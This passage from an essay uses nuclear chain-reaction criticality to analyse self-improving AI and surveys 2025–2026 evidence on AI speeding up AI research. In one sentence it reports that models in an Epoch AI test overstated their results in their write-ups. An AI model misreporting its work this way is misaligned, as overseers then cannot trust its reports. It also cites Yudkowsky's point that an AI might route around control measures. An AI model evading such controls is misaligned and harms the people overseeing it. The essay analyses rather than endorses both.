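Some neuroscientists read the passage as an early statement of the critical brain hypothesis, which holds that networks of neurons work close to the point where activity neither dies away nor grows. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex. They found a k of about 1, and the burst sizes followed the pattern expected from a critical branching process. In models, a network near this point can respond to the widest range of inputs.

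The hypothesis has gained support since then but is still disputed. Processes that are not critical can produce similar patterns, and electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons, which distorts estimates of k. In 2018 Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann corrected for this limited sampling and estimated k at about 0.98 in living animals, which is slightly sub-critical. In 2025 Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew analysed 140 data sets and argued that much of the disagreement came from a choice of method.

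This is a loose reading of Turing. He was counting ideas, and a single idea presumably involves many neurons. He also thought super-critical minds were the most productive, whereas runaway activity in a brain is more like an epileptic seizure. Good's model of the cortex, in which feedback damps activity that rises too high, is closer to these neuroscientists' view.

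## Chain-reaction models of self-improving AI and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Good did not explain why the gains from one machine to the next should not shrink. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and how much it gains when it reinvests that gain. He quotes Good's paragraph and then illustrates the question with a nuclear pile.

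### Yudkowsky's pile

The pile that Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942 had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later, enough time for a 16,000-fold increase.

The level rose this slowly because of delayed neutrons. Most of the neutrons from a fission come out at once, but about 0.6% come out later, when the fragments of the nucleus decay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, too low for the reaction to grow, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived.

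If k had been 1.0006 without delayed neutrons, Yudkowsky writes, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The doubling time would probably have been closer to a second, because doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations and a generation in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. Either would have been too fast for people moving a rod by hand. Raising k by little more than half a per cent would have brought the pile to that point, and the slow growth beforehand would have given no warning. Fermi was safe because he understood the atoms well enough to predict this, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar prediction about AI.

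He then describes three positions on self-improving AI, each with its own metaphorical k. In the first, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the figure to 6.915, and further reinvestment barely changes it. On this view, millions of artificial John von Neumanns would achieve little more than one.

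If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, AI becomes one contributor among billions, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

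The third case, the "intelligence explosion", has a k well above 1 and no delay. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more computers. The gains have to come quickly, because an AI that had to wait for somebody to build a chip factory before each improvement would be more like a pile that depends on delayed neutrons.

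Yudkowsky says in a footnote that "no argument by analogy is intended", since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He points out that if someone inserts a control rod, the bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out". An AI might look for a way around whatever people put in its path, so he thinks economics is a better guide than physics. This seriously limits the comparison, because Fermi could set k by moving a rod, whereas the k of a self-improving machine might depend partly on what the machine was trying to do.

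People also use the history of nuclear weapons to argue that AI progress will be abrupt. Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) separates this argument from the one about chain reactions. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. But older explosives also worked by chain reactions. The jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. A pile going critical is at most an analogy for how one AI system, or one group of them, might suddenly take off.

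### A different threshold

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data on AI research to argue that once AI automates that research, feedback could outweigh diminishing returns (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought). That August, Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the argument into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation assumes that AI has replaced every human researcher at a company and that the company's computing power stays constant, so any further progress must come from better software.

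Whether this progress speeds up depends on a number called r, equal to λα/β. λ is lower when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, α is how much research depends on thinking rather than computer experiments, and β is higher when the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster. If research labour grows steadily, the software doubles r times in the long run for each doubling of labour. Once AI does the research, better software adds to the labour, so each doubling of the software can lead to r more.

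That makes r sound like k, but the two thresholds separate different things. Let R be the level of the software, starting at 1. In the simplest case, with β = 1 and convenient units of time, it follows

dR/dt = R^r

| r | Level of software at time t | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

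At r = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software keeps improving without limit. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the software level becomes infinite at t = 1. Activity in a sub-critical pile, unlike the software in either case, dies away without a supply of neutrons from outside.

The two thresholds differ because a pile uses up its neutrons, while a discovery remains available after somebody has made it. Even AI researchers that never got better would go on finding improvements, though more and more slowly. So k = 1 is the boundary between dying away and growing, while r = 1 is the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up. The neutron count in a super-critical pile with a fixed k doubles at regular intervals, so the pile corresponds to software with an r of exactly 1.

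Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. That estimate follows mostly from the range they chose. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the two limits, which puts 58% of it above 1. They also let r fall as the software approaches a ceiling, so nothing in their simulation becomes infinite. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

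### Ideas that grow into theories

Turing's question was about ideas, and some of the best evidence on it now comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. The answer is no. According to the mathematics site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument for a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

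Nobody knew the counterexample, so nobody could have told the model what it was. This refutes Lady Lovelace's objection in the strict form Turing gave it. The counterexample is much weaker evidence that the model is super-critical, because people had posed the problem decades earlier and a sub-critical mind can also turn one idea into many. Turing described a theory that extends to ever more remote ideas. A model would match that description more closely if it went from the counterexample to new problems worth solving, and from those to others, without being asked.

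Mathematics also makes it easy to throw out bad ideas, because a computer can check a proof. AI models have done less well where testing an idea is slow and expensive. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

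METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, looked directly for invention by AI models. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had each model propose experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. None of the 540 submitted solutions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But human experts working on the same problems did not invent anything by this standard either, and 72% of their solutions combined known components. Problems of this size may not require invention, so the result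 is little evidence of a difference between the models and people.

### Machines that improve machines

The evidence is stronger for Good's kind of feedback, in which AI helps to build better AI. Jaffe and Sherburn mainly measured how much compute a model's experiments used to reach a given score, compared with the best human attempt on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

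Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the final scores do not show the same acceleration. They have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

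METR uses a broader measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put this at around 50 minutes for the best models, doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about five doublings in twenty months, although the newer figure comes from harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

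OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents used by the company's own researchers completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

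The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where a team from METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

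### Output from an external source

None of these results shows that k is above 1, because a sub-critical pile can also become more and more active if somebody keeps feeding it. Suppose that S neutrons arrive from outside in each generation. Once the level N has settled, it consists of the S new arrivals and the kN neutrons that the previous generation produced, so N = S + kN and

N = S/(1 − k)

With S = 100, the pile holds 200 neutrons at k = 0.5 and 1,000 at k = 0.9. It also holds 1,000 at k = 0.5 if S rises to 500. Someone who knew only that the level had gone from 200 to 1,000 could not tell whether k or S had increased.

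It is hard to tell from the trend alone whether k has reached 1. As long as S doubles every year, the level does too, even if k stays at 0.5. Growth can also speed up while k is below 1. If S is constant, the level doubles each time k moves halfway to 1, from 0.9 to 0.95 and then to 0.975. So METR's steady doublings, and even a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, are compatible with a k below 1.

In AI research, the external source is people and computing power. Researchers choose most of the problems and judge the answers, and companies provide more computing power each year. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

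METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them proportionately more computing for experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. One version of his model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of what it did.

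In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reads the same assessment as evidence of very strong feedback. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasons that software is only one contributor to AI progress and labour only one contributor to software, so AI must have sped up the researchers' work by a factor of four to nine to double progress overall. Because improvements get harder to find, that factor must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and she guesses it is now about ten. The range of four to nine comes from giving labour and computing for experiments roughly equal weight, which means labour must speed up by the square of the two- to threefold gain in software progress. If computing for experiments grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suggests, the necessary speed-up is smaller.

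The extra computing may not be entirely external either. If better AI brings in more money and the money buys more computers, then the pile itself produces some of the supply. This feedback is slow because people have to build the data centres, so it resembles the delayed neutrons in Chicago. AI's direct contribution to research might likewise give a k below 1, with the feedback through money and construction raising it above 1. In that case AI development would be growing, but no faster than people could build data centres.

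Fermi's procedure suggests how to find out whether a process is super-critical. His team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, and at each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as S/(1 − k) predicts. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The test worked because the team waited after each step while nothing else changed.

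For AI, this would mean keeping computing power and human help constant while each generation of models develops the next. If progress leveled off, the system would be sub-critical. If progress continued, r would be below 1 if each doubling took longer than the last, and above 1 if each took less time. Waiting for progress to level off could take too long, because a pile with a k of 0.99 needs 69 generations to get halfway to its final level. Comparing successive gains would be quicker, because in a pile with a constant source, each increase in the level is k times the one before.

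TasteVal is a partial test, since it gives every model the same computing budget and coding agent. But companies with growing staff and budgets built the models it compares, so it tests only one stage of the loop. A small-scale version of the full experiment would have each model train its successor on a fixed budget, without human help, for several generations.

A company is unlikely to freeze its computing budget to measure the effect. Outsiders could still estimate it from records of how much labour, experimental computing and AI assistance went into each improvement. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods themselves), but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment.
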